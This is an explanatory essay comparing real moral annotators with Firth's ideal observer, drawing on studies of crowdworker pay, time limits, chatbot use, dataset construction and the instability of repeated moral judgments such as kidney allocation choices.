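# How far real annotators fall from an ideal moral judge in information, impartiality and attention

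## What an ideal judge would need, and how moral labels are made

A moral label is a recorded verdict that an act, a person or a piece of AI output is right, wrong, acceptable, harmful, or better than some alternative. AI developers train systems on these labels, and researchers use them to test how closely a system's moral judgments match those of people. Some of the annotators who provide the labels are experts, but many are crowdworkers, who do short tasks through an online platform and usually have no special training. On one view in moral philosophy, a moral verdict is correct when an ideal judge would give it. This imagined judge knows all the relevant facts, has no stake in the case, attends to it fully and judges consistently. Real annotators don't meet all of these conditions, and this can change their verdicts.

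In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people from Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants, which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years, could work ten hours a week afterwards and is of normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years, could work thirty hours a week and is overweight. Half of the answers took seven seconds or less. About 63% of them favoured Patient A.

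An ideal judge would know more than the five facts on the screen: why Patient B is overweight and whether it bears on the transplant, who else could look after the dependents, and how long each patient could wait for another kidney. The judge would weigh all of this together, would not favor a patient for resembling a relative, and would give the same answer the next day. Because both patients are fictional, there is in one sense nothing more to know about them, but the missing facts begin to matter when someone uses the answers to build a tool that ranks real patients. Participants in the studies that *Indecision Modeling* (2020) reports saw only three facts: age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents.

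### Firth's ideal observer

The best-known description of such a judge comes from the American philosopher Roderick Firth. His 1952 paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" proposed that to call an act right or wrong is to say how an "ideal observer" would react to it. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, list the six conditions that Firth set, which in plain words come to this:

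- Omniscience: the observer knows every fact that is not itself a fact about right and wrong.
- Omnipercipience: the observer can picture all those facts at once, as vividly as if they were in view.
- Disinterestedness: the observer has no stake in the verdict.
- Dispassionateness: emotions such as anger or fear do not distort the observer's reaction.
- Consistency: the observer reacts to the same case in the same way every time.
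- Normality: in all other respects the observer is an ordinary human being.

The ideal observer is not required to know moral facts, because that would define the right verdict as the one given by someone who already knows it, which is circular. Firth's reason for requiring knowledge of all the other facts, not just the relevant ones, also matters to anyone writing a labelling task. Calling a fact irrelevant means that an ideal observer would react the same way without it, so a list of relevant facts presupposes the observer it is supposed to help define.

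The philosopher Richard Brandt suggested getting round this by starting with an observer who believes nothing, adding true beliefs, and counting a fact as relevant if it changes the observer's reaction. Firth objected that an observer who knows that a man and a woman are unmarried, but not that they are engaged, won't react on learning that the man has married someone else, so the test will miss the broken promise. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, repairs the test by adding the facts in every possible order, so that each one has a chance to change the reaction. The repair may well succeed as a definition, but nobody could carry it out, so whoever writes the kidney case still has to decide without it to include weight and leave out diagnosis.

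Firth deliberately left love and compassion off his list. He thought compassionate people judge better because they tend to be knowledgeable and disinterested, and the list already includes both traits. Campbell instead puts benevolence at the centre. He also drops omnipercipience, arguing that a judge who cares about everyone's welfare needs to know how much a patient will suffer but needs no extraordinary power to imagine it. Another objection is that Firth asked for too much. He himself wrote that any plausible description of the observer would be a partial description of God, which makes it hard to say how anyone could learn the observer's reactions. David Hume and Adam Smith had measured moral judgments against an idealised spectator in the eighteenth century, and Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* returns to Smith for a judge who is informed and impartial but still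 within human reach.

These disputes matter less for studying annotators than for ethics. *Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2013) explains that philosophers choose the ideal traits to remove familiar human flaws: false beliefs, missing information, bias in one's own favour, and inconsistency. Nearly everyone would count those flaws against an annotator.

Firth's conditions can be sorted under three headings. Information covers omniscience, and impartiality covers disinterestedness and dispassionateness. Attention covers reading all the facts presented, considering them together, and taking as much care over the sixtieth case as over the first. Firth does not list attention and did not need to, since an observer who sees everything at once cannot overlook anything. It is a practical reading of omnipercipience and, in part, of consistency. Annotators meet only one of Firth's conditions, normality,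 without trying.

The theory does not require annotators to imagine themselves as the observer. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) stresses that the theory gives a standard of correctness and leaves open how people should reach their verdicts; one can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation. So an annotator can fall far short of the ideal conditions and still reach the ideal verdict. In an easier pair from Boerstler and colleagues' experiment, Patient A stood to gain 20 years of life and had two dependents, while Patient B stood to gain five and had none. Half of the answers took five seconds or less, and more than 99% favoured Patient A. On the facts given, an ideal judge would probably agree. We therefore need separate evidence for how far annotators fall short of the ideal conditions and how much that affects their verdicts.

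A difference between annotators' labels and an ideal judge's verdict is an error only if the ideal verdict is the standard. On the view that human labels are correct by definition, the same findings describe how people judge and don't show that the labels are wrong.

### From a case to a label

Someone first writes the item to be judged. In research on moral preferences, it is commonly a pair of options, like the two patients. In work on chatbots, it is often a pair of replies to the same request, and the annotator picks the better or less harmful one. The instructions then set the question, and small choices of wording matter. For example, Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney, not who the participant would give it to. For chatbot replies, the instructions may also have to explain what counts as harmful, so part of the moral judgment is made before any annotator sees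 the replies.

When recruiting on Prolific, Boerstler and colleagues excluded users with approval ratings below 98% or fewer than 50 earlier submissions, and anyone who had already taken part in one of their kidney studies. These rules select for experience and a record of satisfying the people who set tasks, which are not moral qualifications. Each session had 60 cases, including two attention checks in which one patient would *lose* years of life from the transplant. The researchers discarded any session in which the participant failed either check. Such checks catch people who are not reading at all, but they are little help in judging how hard the others were thinking.

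Platforms commonly pay by the completed task. At 20 cents an item, for example, a worker earns $12 an hour doing one item a minute and $24 doing two.

Aggregation turns the answers of several people into one label. The simplest method is a majority vote: if three annotators call a reply harmful and two call it acceptable, the dataset may record "harmful" and nothing else. For choices between pairs, researchers often fit a statistical model instead. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature of a patient a weight and assumes that

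log [ P(A chosen) / P(B chosen) ] = *w*₁ × (difference in years gained) + *w*₂ × (difference in dependents) + …

with one term for every feature. If the right-hand side is zero, the model predicts a coin toss. If it is 1 in A's favour, the model predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, and if it is 2, about 88%. A computer finds the weights that best fit the recorded choices. Developers of chatbots commonly use the same mathematics to train a reward model, a program that scores replies by how likely people are to prefer them, and then adjust the chatbot to earn high scores.

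The weights let a program judge cases that no annotator saw. That is their purpose, but it is also risky because the weights reflect whatever influenced the annotators. If people passed over Patient B out of distaste for heavy people, rather than because of any view about transplants, the weight on obesity would reflect that distaste, and the program would apply it to every later patient.

Researchers also use labels to test models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) both give language models kidney dilemmas and compare their answers with what earlier studies found in people, including how often people disagree or cannot decide. Such a test can penalize a model for departing from a human error or reward it for copying one.

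### The four parts of a label

A simple model keeps the different ways of going wrong apart:

label = ideal verdict + shared bias + personal bias + occasion noise

Suppose annotators rate how acceptable a certain lie is on a scale from 0 to 100, and an ideal judge would say 40. Annotators as a group are too lenient by 15 points, which is the shared bias. One of them is consistently 5 points stricter than the group, which is her personal bias. She rates the item on a day when she is in a good mood, which adds 3 points of occasion noise. Her label is 40 + 15 − 5 + 3 = 53. Averaging over a thousand annotators would remove nearly all of the personal bias and occasion noise, because these vary in both directions. The average would settle near 55, and adding more annotators would not bring it closer to 40 because the shared bias would remain.

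A researcher can detect occasion noise by giving the same person the same case again with nothing relevant changed, as in the kidney experiments. Boerstler and colleagues point out that most surveys of moral preferences for AI include each question only once. These surveys rest on the assumption that people have stable and well-defined moral preferences. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) uses interviews with lay people to question that assumption.

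Measuring personal bias requires comparing different people's ratings, but a single round of ratings overstates the bias because it mixes lasting differences between people with day-to-day variation in each person's answers. Suppose ratings of the lie have a variance of 100 across annotators, and one annotator's ratings of it on different days have a variance of 36. If lasting differences and daily variation are independent, their variances add, so personal bias accounts for 64. Without the repeated ratings, a researcher would attribute all 100 to personal bias.

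Shared bias is harder to measure because every annotator has it. An experiment can measure part of it by changing one condition. The researcher randomly assigns annotators to see more facts, work against a deadline, or have a financial stake in the outcome, then compares the group averages. If fuller facts lower the average rating of the lie from 55 to 47, then missing facts accounted for 8 of the 15 points of shared bias. That inference assumes that the better-informed group is closer to the ideal, which the data cannot establish. The other 7 points remain unexplained, and in a real study nobody would know how many remained, because labels alone cannot separate the ideal verdict from the bias that all annotators share.

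The model simplifies in two ways. First, it adds up points, which suits ratings. When an annotator must choose between two patients, the sum describes how strongly they lean toward one, but the label records only which one they chose. Second, the model assumes one ideal verdict for each case. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, notes that philosophers are divided on this. Some versions of the theory allow ideal observers to disagree, though he has argued that there is no reason to expect them to. Giubilini and Savulescu propose a software adviser that would measure each choice against the user's own principles. On a view like theirs, some of what the model counts as personal bias would be a legitimate difference in values. "Bias" here means a steady departure in one direction, not necessarily a prejudice.

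Studies of annotation often report one further number, the agreement coefficient kappa, which corrects raw agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators sort the same 100 chatbot replies into harmful and acceptable. Both call the same 10 harmful and the same 70 acceptable. They disagree on the other 20, with each calling a different 10 harmful. They agree on 80% of the replies, but each calls 20% harmful, and two people labeling at random at that rate would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each annotator had called half of the replies harmful, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have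 given a kappa of 0.6. Personal bias and occasion noise both tend to lower kappa, but shared bias may not, because two annotators who make exactly the same mistakes still have a kappa of 1.

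## What records of annotation work show about time, pay and attention

An ideal judge takes as long as a case needs, but paid annotators usually work to a time limit that someone else sets. Most of what outsiders know about these limits comes from journalists, unions and campaigners, because technology companies rarely name the firms that supply their annotators, and many annotators sign agreements not to discuss the work. Some academic teams describe their own labelling projects in more detail, and one has published a log of when its annotators entered each label.

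### Timers, pay and training

Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic raters for the Guardian article *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*. Google hires GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, to rate and moderate the output of products such as its Gemini chatbot. One rater began with 30 minutes for each task. After about six months the limit fell to 15 minutes, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate a response of about 500 words, sometimes more. She told Bansal that the tighter limit made her question the quality of her work. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, had to finish each task within 10 minutes and complete dozens a day, many of them involving violent or sexual material.

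Ten minutes is far longer than the few seconds many answers took in the kidney experiments. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, so a 15-minute limit leaves perhaps 13 for checking and judging. That may be plenty for a reply about film times but far too little for one about chemotherapy. Another GlobalLogic worker had to handle that subject without any medical training. Google used to let raters skip prompts outside their expertise, but in December 2024 it told contractors to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

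Raters also told Bansal that their guidelines changed too quickly to apply consistently. According to Sawyer, a reply that repeated a user's racial slur broke the rules until early 2025 but was acceptable afterwards. (Google says its policies on hate speech have not changed.) A rater who followed both versions would label the same reply differently without having changed her mind. A researcher who saw only the final ratings would also mistake some disagreements for agreement, because two raters who disagreed met to settle on an answer. One worker said that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into giving way.

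Google told the Guardian that the ratings are among "many aggregated data points" for measuring how well its systems work, and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hurried ratings would distort those measurements rather than feed directly into training. The statement does not rule out an indirect effect, since engineers could change a model because of what the measurements show.

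Ten interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The largest recent survey of American data workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. About 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped or escalated a task because of the time limit, and 33% did so every week. Only 14% found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear.

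According to the report's headline figure on training, 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they lack adequate training for. That figure seems to count everyone who did not answer "never". Some 46% said it happened several times a week or more, and another 37% said at least once a month, which is a loose sense of "regularly".

Nobody has a list of data workers to sample at random. The union tested the questions on its own members, then spread the survey through social media and worker networks. People with a grievance are more likely to come across such a survey and finish it, so the percentages probably overstate how widespread the problems are, by an unknown amount. The respondents also include search raters, content writers and moderators, many of whom seldom make a moral judgment at work. A self-selected sample can still show that a practice exists and how it works. One worker at Telus,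 a large supplier of raters, said he had five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, and was paid for five minutes even if he took ten. A former worker on the platform Outlier said that on some projects a task expired after an hour and the worker earned nothing for it.

Some workplace rules give annotators a stake in the label, which Firth's ideal observer must not have. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to maintain 97% accuracy while forbidding them to ask one another too many questions. A moderator under that rule has good reason to give the answer she thinks the checker expects, even where she would judge differently. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for short online tasks, the people who set tasks can reject work and refuse to pay for it. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James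 and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine MTurk workers about labelling hate speech and concluded that these working arrangements, as well as the workers' own views, shaped the labels.

The companies that set the timers are often under pressure themselves. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinational companies, maps at least 30 suppliers of data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Dias's *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (2026), SOMO found that one technology company could account for 48% of a supplier's profits, while the technology companies spread their work over many suppliers and could choose among them. SOMO argues that this lets the technology companies push down prices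 and shorten deadlines for people they do not employ. Amazon replied that it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers, and Appen, one of the suppliers, said it introduced fair pay rates in 2025. The contracts help explain why time limits tighten, but they are not evidence about the labels.

Pay varies widely. The median in the American survey was $15 an hour, and Bansal's raters started at $16, or $21 for "super raters", who often have advanced degrees. AFP (2025) interviewed a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Dias, who reported on Appen's workers in Brazil in 2023 and 2024, found people earning about 10 cents for each post or advertisement they checked for Meta. They had to check 40 an hour, or one every 90 seconds, on subjects that included politics and catastrophic floods. Fairwork's *Cloudwork Report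 2025* (2025) rated 16 online work platforms on their treatment of workers, and half scored 2 or less out of 10. Prolific, which supplied the participants for the kidney experiments, was one of seven with clear contract terms.

A much better-paid tier of annotators has also emerged. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruiting programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train and evaluate models, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. At $150 an hour, fifteen minutes of work costs $37.50, against $4 for a rater on $16 an hour. Higher pay may attract people who know more about the subject, but it does not guarantee them enough time, and Bianet calls even this work precarious. Their qualifications may also go unused. One worker with a doctorate told the union's researchers that people with and without advanced degrees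 were doing the same tasks. The specialisms in demand are mostly technical or commercial, so it is unclear how much this shift has improved moral labels.

### How two moral datasets were made

None of these accounts follows a moral label from the worker to a finished dataset. For that we need academic projects, and two from 2020 still matter because so much later work relies on them. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 datasets and traced the vast majority to ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and Scruples. All three rely mainly on crowdworkers and on Reddit, a discussion site where people post their quarrels and strangers vote on who was in the wrong.

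*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples built largely through MTurk. Workers who had passed a qualification test wrote most of the scenarios. For the section on everyday morality, each worker described one act that was clearly wrong and another that was not. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers threw out those with low agreement. They kept longer cases from Reddit only where at least 100 people had voted and at least 95% agreed. The datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, only refers readers to the main paper for information on pay.

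These checks catch careless labels but don't correct biases that annotators share. They also remove cases on which people differ, which by design leaves mostly easy ones. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong in ETHICS, although the speaker could be a firefighter, because Hendrycks and colleagues assume that the text contains everything essential. A hurried worker and an ideal judge will usually agree on cases like that, as they probably would on the easier pair of kidney patients. High agreement in ETHICS is therefore weak evidence that crowdworkers would do as well on a hard case.

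Some of its questions don't ask for a moral verdict. In the part about what people deserve, a claim counts as reasonable if an impartial third party could see why an ordinary person would make it. This third party resembles an ideal judge, but only has to recognise what ordinary people find plausible.

Hendrycks and colleagues also had ten MTurk workers in India relabel each short example in the everyday-morality test set. The workers' majority label matched the original 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings rather than different values. If so, even this small gap is partly due to a lack of information.

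*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes et al., 2020) collects rules of thumb about everyday conduct, along with judgments of them. It used 137 workers who had passed an extensive qualification process, and 50 workers judged each of 400 rules. Fifty judgments show well how much people differ over a rule, but each person judged it only once, so personal bias can't be separated from occasion noise.

Pay and pace are easier to work out for *SQuARe* (2023), a Korean dataset of sensitive questions and acceptable responses. *SQuARe* reports paying 258 crowdworkers 100 to 120 won a question and expecting them to answer two or three a minute. At that speed they would earn at least 12,000 won an hour, which the paper notes is above the legal minimum of 9,620. A worker who spent a full minute on each question would have earned only 6,000 to 7,200 won an hour, well below the minimum, so these terms would push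 people to hurry even without a timer.

### Ten weeks of timestamps

A log of labels can give more direct evidence about attention than working conditions do. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) analysed an unusually complete log in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three undergraduates, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round on 65 tweets, they labelled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. They worked alone, chose their own hours and received the university's standard hourly pay. The software recorded when they entered each label and did not show them one another's answers.

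Agreement fell steadily, from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth. This version of kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, which is 20% for five labels. A kappa of 0.92 therefore means that two annotators gave the same label to about 94% of tweets, and 0.60 means they agreed on 68%. The kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by a common convention, and reporting only that figure would have hidden the decline.

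Harder tweets do not seem to be the explanation, because agreement was almost the same for short and long tweets, and for tweets that a language-identification program ranked as most likely Setswana and those it did not. But the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly for two of the three annotators. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the annotators were increasingly labelling on autopilot.

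That reading is plausible, but the change in average run length is small. Negative and neutral tweets each make up over 40% of the finished dataset, so putting its labels in random order would produce an average run of about 1.6. An annotator who began to label more tweets neutral would produce longer runs even while reading every tweet. Using neutral as a default could itself be a sign of declining attention, or the later batches may have contained more neutral tweets.

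Working faster did not appear to lower agreement. The typical gap between one label and the next fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. But the annotators sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and they had stopped getting faster by the time agreement collapsed in the fifth. Tweets on which all three agreed had taken about as long as those on which they did not. These students set their own pace and earned the same per hour however fast they worked, so the finding is weak evidence about the effect of a deadline imposed by an employer. Finding out whether time pressure changes moral verdicts requires experiments.

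The strongest predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three annotators had labelled the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy and a similar sense of where the boundaries lie. They also point to the academic calendar, since the students fitted the labelling around other work. The fifth batch coincided with end-of-quarter tests and deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. The average gap between the first and last label was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh. The table is hard to interpret because the widely spaced labels mostly came from the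 later batches, where fatigue, boredom or exams could have lowered agreement even if the spacing had no effect.

The 0.98 agreement also needs explaining, because the researchers argue that the line between negative and neutral is blurred in Setswana political talk, where people often criticise indirectly. Three careful people working independently ought to disagree about some of those tweets. The students finished within a minute of one another 901 times. At 20 seconds a tweet, that means they were no more than about three tweets apart, so they must often have started together and kept the same pace. They may have been in the same room. If they discussed the difficult tweets, the near-perfect agreement reflects conversation as much as care. The published log doesn't show whether they did.

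It would be rash to apply these numbers to moral labels, because they come from a very small sample of three students at one university, who were judging positive or negative tone rather than right and wrong. The general pattern is more useful. A team can pass its training, score well overall and still be labelling quite differently by the end, which only shows up in batch-by-batch figures. Those figures show that the annotators drifted apart, but not which of them, if any, moved away from the right answer.

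### Annotators who use chatbots

A worker short of time can also hand the task to a chatbot. Dias found that some of the Brazilians checking posts for Meta used ChatGPT to help classify them. Measured rates of chatbot use come mostly from surveys and writing tasks, and differ greatly between platforms.

The newest figures come from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which reports a five-minute survey about drones and privacy run in July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 people on MTurk as probable chatbot users. All the participants lived in the United States and had approval ratings above 98%, about the same threshold that Boerstler and colleagues set for the kidney studies. The Prolific sample is so small that four flagged people out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%, but the gap between the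 platforms is far too large to be due to chance.

Xu and Malkin recorded what participants copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied text out of the survey and pasted in outside text of at least ten words, anyone who pasted at least once for every open question, and anyone who admitted to using AI. They could not independently confirm who had used AI. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may point to a coordinated operation rather than dozens of separate people. Some of that 83.7% may therefore reflect organised fraud more than the habits of ordinary crowdworkers.

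Earlier estimates, which Xu and Malkin summarise, lie in between. One team estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used chatbots when summarising texts, and in another study 34% of online survey participants admitted using them. The tasks and methods differ too much to infer a trend from these numbers.

Researchers who hire crowdworkers often miss chatbot-written answers or are unsure how to recognise them. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed responses they thought a chatbot had written. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had overlooked such responses. Unusually fast completion was one of the two most common clues. Yet the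 suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's study were, if anything, slower than everyone else, with a median time of about ten minutes against six.

They also did worse on a simple multiple-choice question that checked whether they had understood the survey, with 67% answering correctly compared with 91% of the rest. The major chatbots all answered it correctly when the researchers tried them. Xu and Malkin guess that these participants used a chatbot for the written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention. Most moral labels are also a choice between options, so workers may give them no thought even when they don't use AI.

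When annotators do take their verdicts from a chatbot, the usual checks can mislead. The written answers that Xu and Malkin flagged were more alike than the rest. Five annotators who consult the same model may agree almost perfectly, and a majority vote would then record the model's bias as a human consensus. A developer who tested a chatbot against those labels would partly be comparing it with itself or a closely related model.

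Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin detected no chatbot use among 50 Prolific participants who had seen such a request. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced the apparent rate to at least 27.5%, but 29% of the responses were then useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy. Nobody in the study seemed to use a browser agent, a program that can read and fill in a web page by itself, because such agents were not yet widely available. The measured rates also depend heavily on pasted text, so they may not include an annotator who asks a chatbot which of two replies is more harmful and then clicks on the answer.

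## Studies that ask the same person the same moral question again

Nobody has an answer key for hard moral cases, but asking a person the same question again can set a minimum for their error rate. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) argue in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. If a person says on Monday that Patient A should get the kidney and on Thursday that Patient B should, at least one answer is wrong. If they pick A eight times and B twice, at least two of the ten answers are wrong, and eight are wrong if B is the right choice.

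This reasoning assumes there is a right answer. If an ideal judge would be content with either patient, neither choice is a mistake. It also assumes nothing relevant has changed between the two occasions, including the person's reasons. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) imagines a friend who gives $50 to a charity collector because he thinks he has a moral duty to donate. A week later he turns another collector away because he thinks he has no such duty. If he had read a persuasive book in the meantime, the change would make sense. Otherwise it is hard to say which verdict deserves more trust.

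### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people on Prolific, most of them British. Their results cover the 288 who returned 6 to 8 days later and passed an attention check both times. Everyone judged six dilemmas in which one death would save five people, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The second round used the same order and changed only the characters' names.

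The average correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell together perfectly. Psychologists often accept 0.70 for a questionnaire. Because a correlation does not show how many people changed sides, the researchers also counted reversals, meaning ratings that crossed the midpoint of the scale.

| Dilemma | The act that costs one life | Correlation | Reversals |
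|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | A surgeon kills a patient for his organs | 0.61 | 8% |
| Footbridge | Pushing a man in front of a runaway railcar | 0.72 | 10% |
| Baby | Smothering a crying baby while soldiers search the house | 0.74 | 12% |
| Shark | Making a noise that draws a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 16% |
| Expedition | Cutting a fellow hostage's throat to win a guard's help | 0.66 | 16% |
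| Gas | Diverting poison gas into a room with one worker | 0.55 | 20% |

Participants reversed 14% of their verdicts on average. The average reversal covered 3.6 points on a scale whose ends are six points apart, so most were more than small shifts around the midpoint. The transplant case had one of the lower correlations but the fewest reversals, probably because most people rejected the killing outright, which left little variation to correlate. About 46% of participants never reversed a verdict, 33% did so once, and the rest did so two to four times, so the inconsistency came from many people changing a few answers rather than from a few careless people.

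To test whether these people had thought the dilemmas over and changed their minds for good reasons, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought participants back for a third round, which yielded 241 usable sets of answers. A change made for a reason should last, but people who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing again between the second and third. Participants who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change. About 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about at least one, but they accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. These self-reports are weak evidence because people often misjudge why they changed their minds. The researchers admit that their test is not conclusive, but they found no sign that reflection caused most of the reversals.

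The instability does not seem to be specific to dilemmas about runaway railcars and sharks. Rehren expected verdicts on these dilemmas to be unusually unstable, but they were about as stable as answers to two standard questionnaires about moral values. People may still hold steady convictions that a quick online survey fails to capture. That would not help anyone who relies on moral labels, because most labels are quick online answers too.

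### The kidney cases, repeated

The kidney studies are closer to the way developers collect preferences for AI. Boerstler and colleagues ran two of them, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. For each pair, the researchers calculated response stability, which is how often a person gave their more common answer. It was 99% or higher for the easy pairs, 86% to 88% for the three hard pairs in the second study, and 90% for the one pair in the first study that truly divided people. On these four pairs, people therefore departed from their usual answer 10 to 14% of the time, although the paper's abstract says 10 to 18%. Only five of the 52 participants in the second study never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

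Careless clicking is unlikely to explain much of this. In the second study, people saw a window after each choice where they could confirm it or go back, and they went back in fewer than 2% of the repeated cases.

A stability of 86% can sound more reassuring than it is. Suppose a person picks Patient A with probability 0.86 and Patient B with probability 0.14, and each occasion is independent of the others. She contradicts herself on two occasions if she picks A and then B, or B and then A:

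0.86 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.86 = 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24

So she gives conflicting answers about one time in four. For the group, the figure is nearer 20%, because some participants never wavered while others answered almost at random. By the same formula, the 14% reversal rate in the six dilemmas corresponds to a stability of about 92%, so people were less consistent on the hard kidney pairs than on the dilemmas. Part of the difference may be due to the format, since only the dilemmas had a neutral option.

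In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with many more people. Their results cover 404 participants who completed three to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Each patient now had eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the new kidney, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

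Hurrying does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers, even though median response times in Boerstler and colleagues' second study were only 5 to 7 seconds. On the hard pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice took a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6 for answers that matched it. Average stability was 92% when only answers that took at least nine seconds were counted, compared with 93% for all answers. Keswani and colleagues also found that slower answers were somewhat less stable. The most likely reason is that close calls take longer and are also easier to answer either way. In both studies, stability was lower where the two patients scored nearly the same on a person's estimated weights. Participants set their own pace, as did the students who labelled Setswana tweets, so the effect of an imposed deadline remains an open question.

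Some of the people who changed their answers may have been indifferent. Someone who thinks that two patients have equal claims can pick one today and the other tomorrow without changing their outlook. Boerstler and colleagues accept this, but point out that the patients would not be indifferent to the choice. The dataset would also record a preference that the person does not have. On one hard pair, 53% of all answers favoured Patient A, but individuals went against their own usual choice about 14% of the time, so it would be rash to conclude that the group prefers Patient A.

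#### How people changed

Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session to see whether people's priorities changed as well as their individual answers. The 196 people with relatively stable answers tended to simplify, relying more and more on the feature they already cared about most. Another 153, whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, kept using many features but considerably changed the weight they gave each one from session to session. The remaining 55 kept roughly the same weights but still answered the repeated pairs inconsistently.

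People may have simplified because they were tired, in which case a developer should trust their earlier answers. But they may also have been working out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues stress that developers cannot tell which happened from a record of choices, because it contains no reasons.

Boerstler and colleagues trained a model on each person's answers from each session and checked how often pairs of models agreed about which patient should get the kidney. In the second study, models of the same person from sessions on different days agreed on about 80% of all possible cases, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. When the researchers simulated someone who followed a fixed rule without exception, the models agreed on 89% of cases. Even that figure was below 100% because 60 answers are too few to pin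 down a person's rule.

#### What instability does to a trained model

Keswani and colleagues then tested how well models could predict answers they had not been trained on. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, when it was trained on everyone's answers together. Better models could not remove all of this error. If a person picks Patient A 86% of the time with no pattern to the exceptions, the best possible strategy is to always predict A, which will be wrong 14% of the time.

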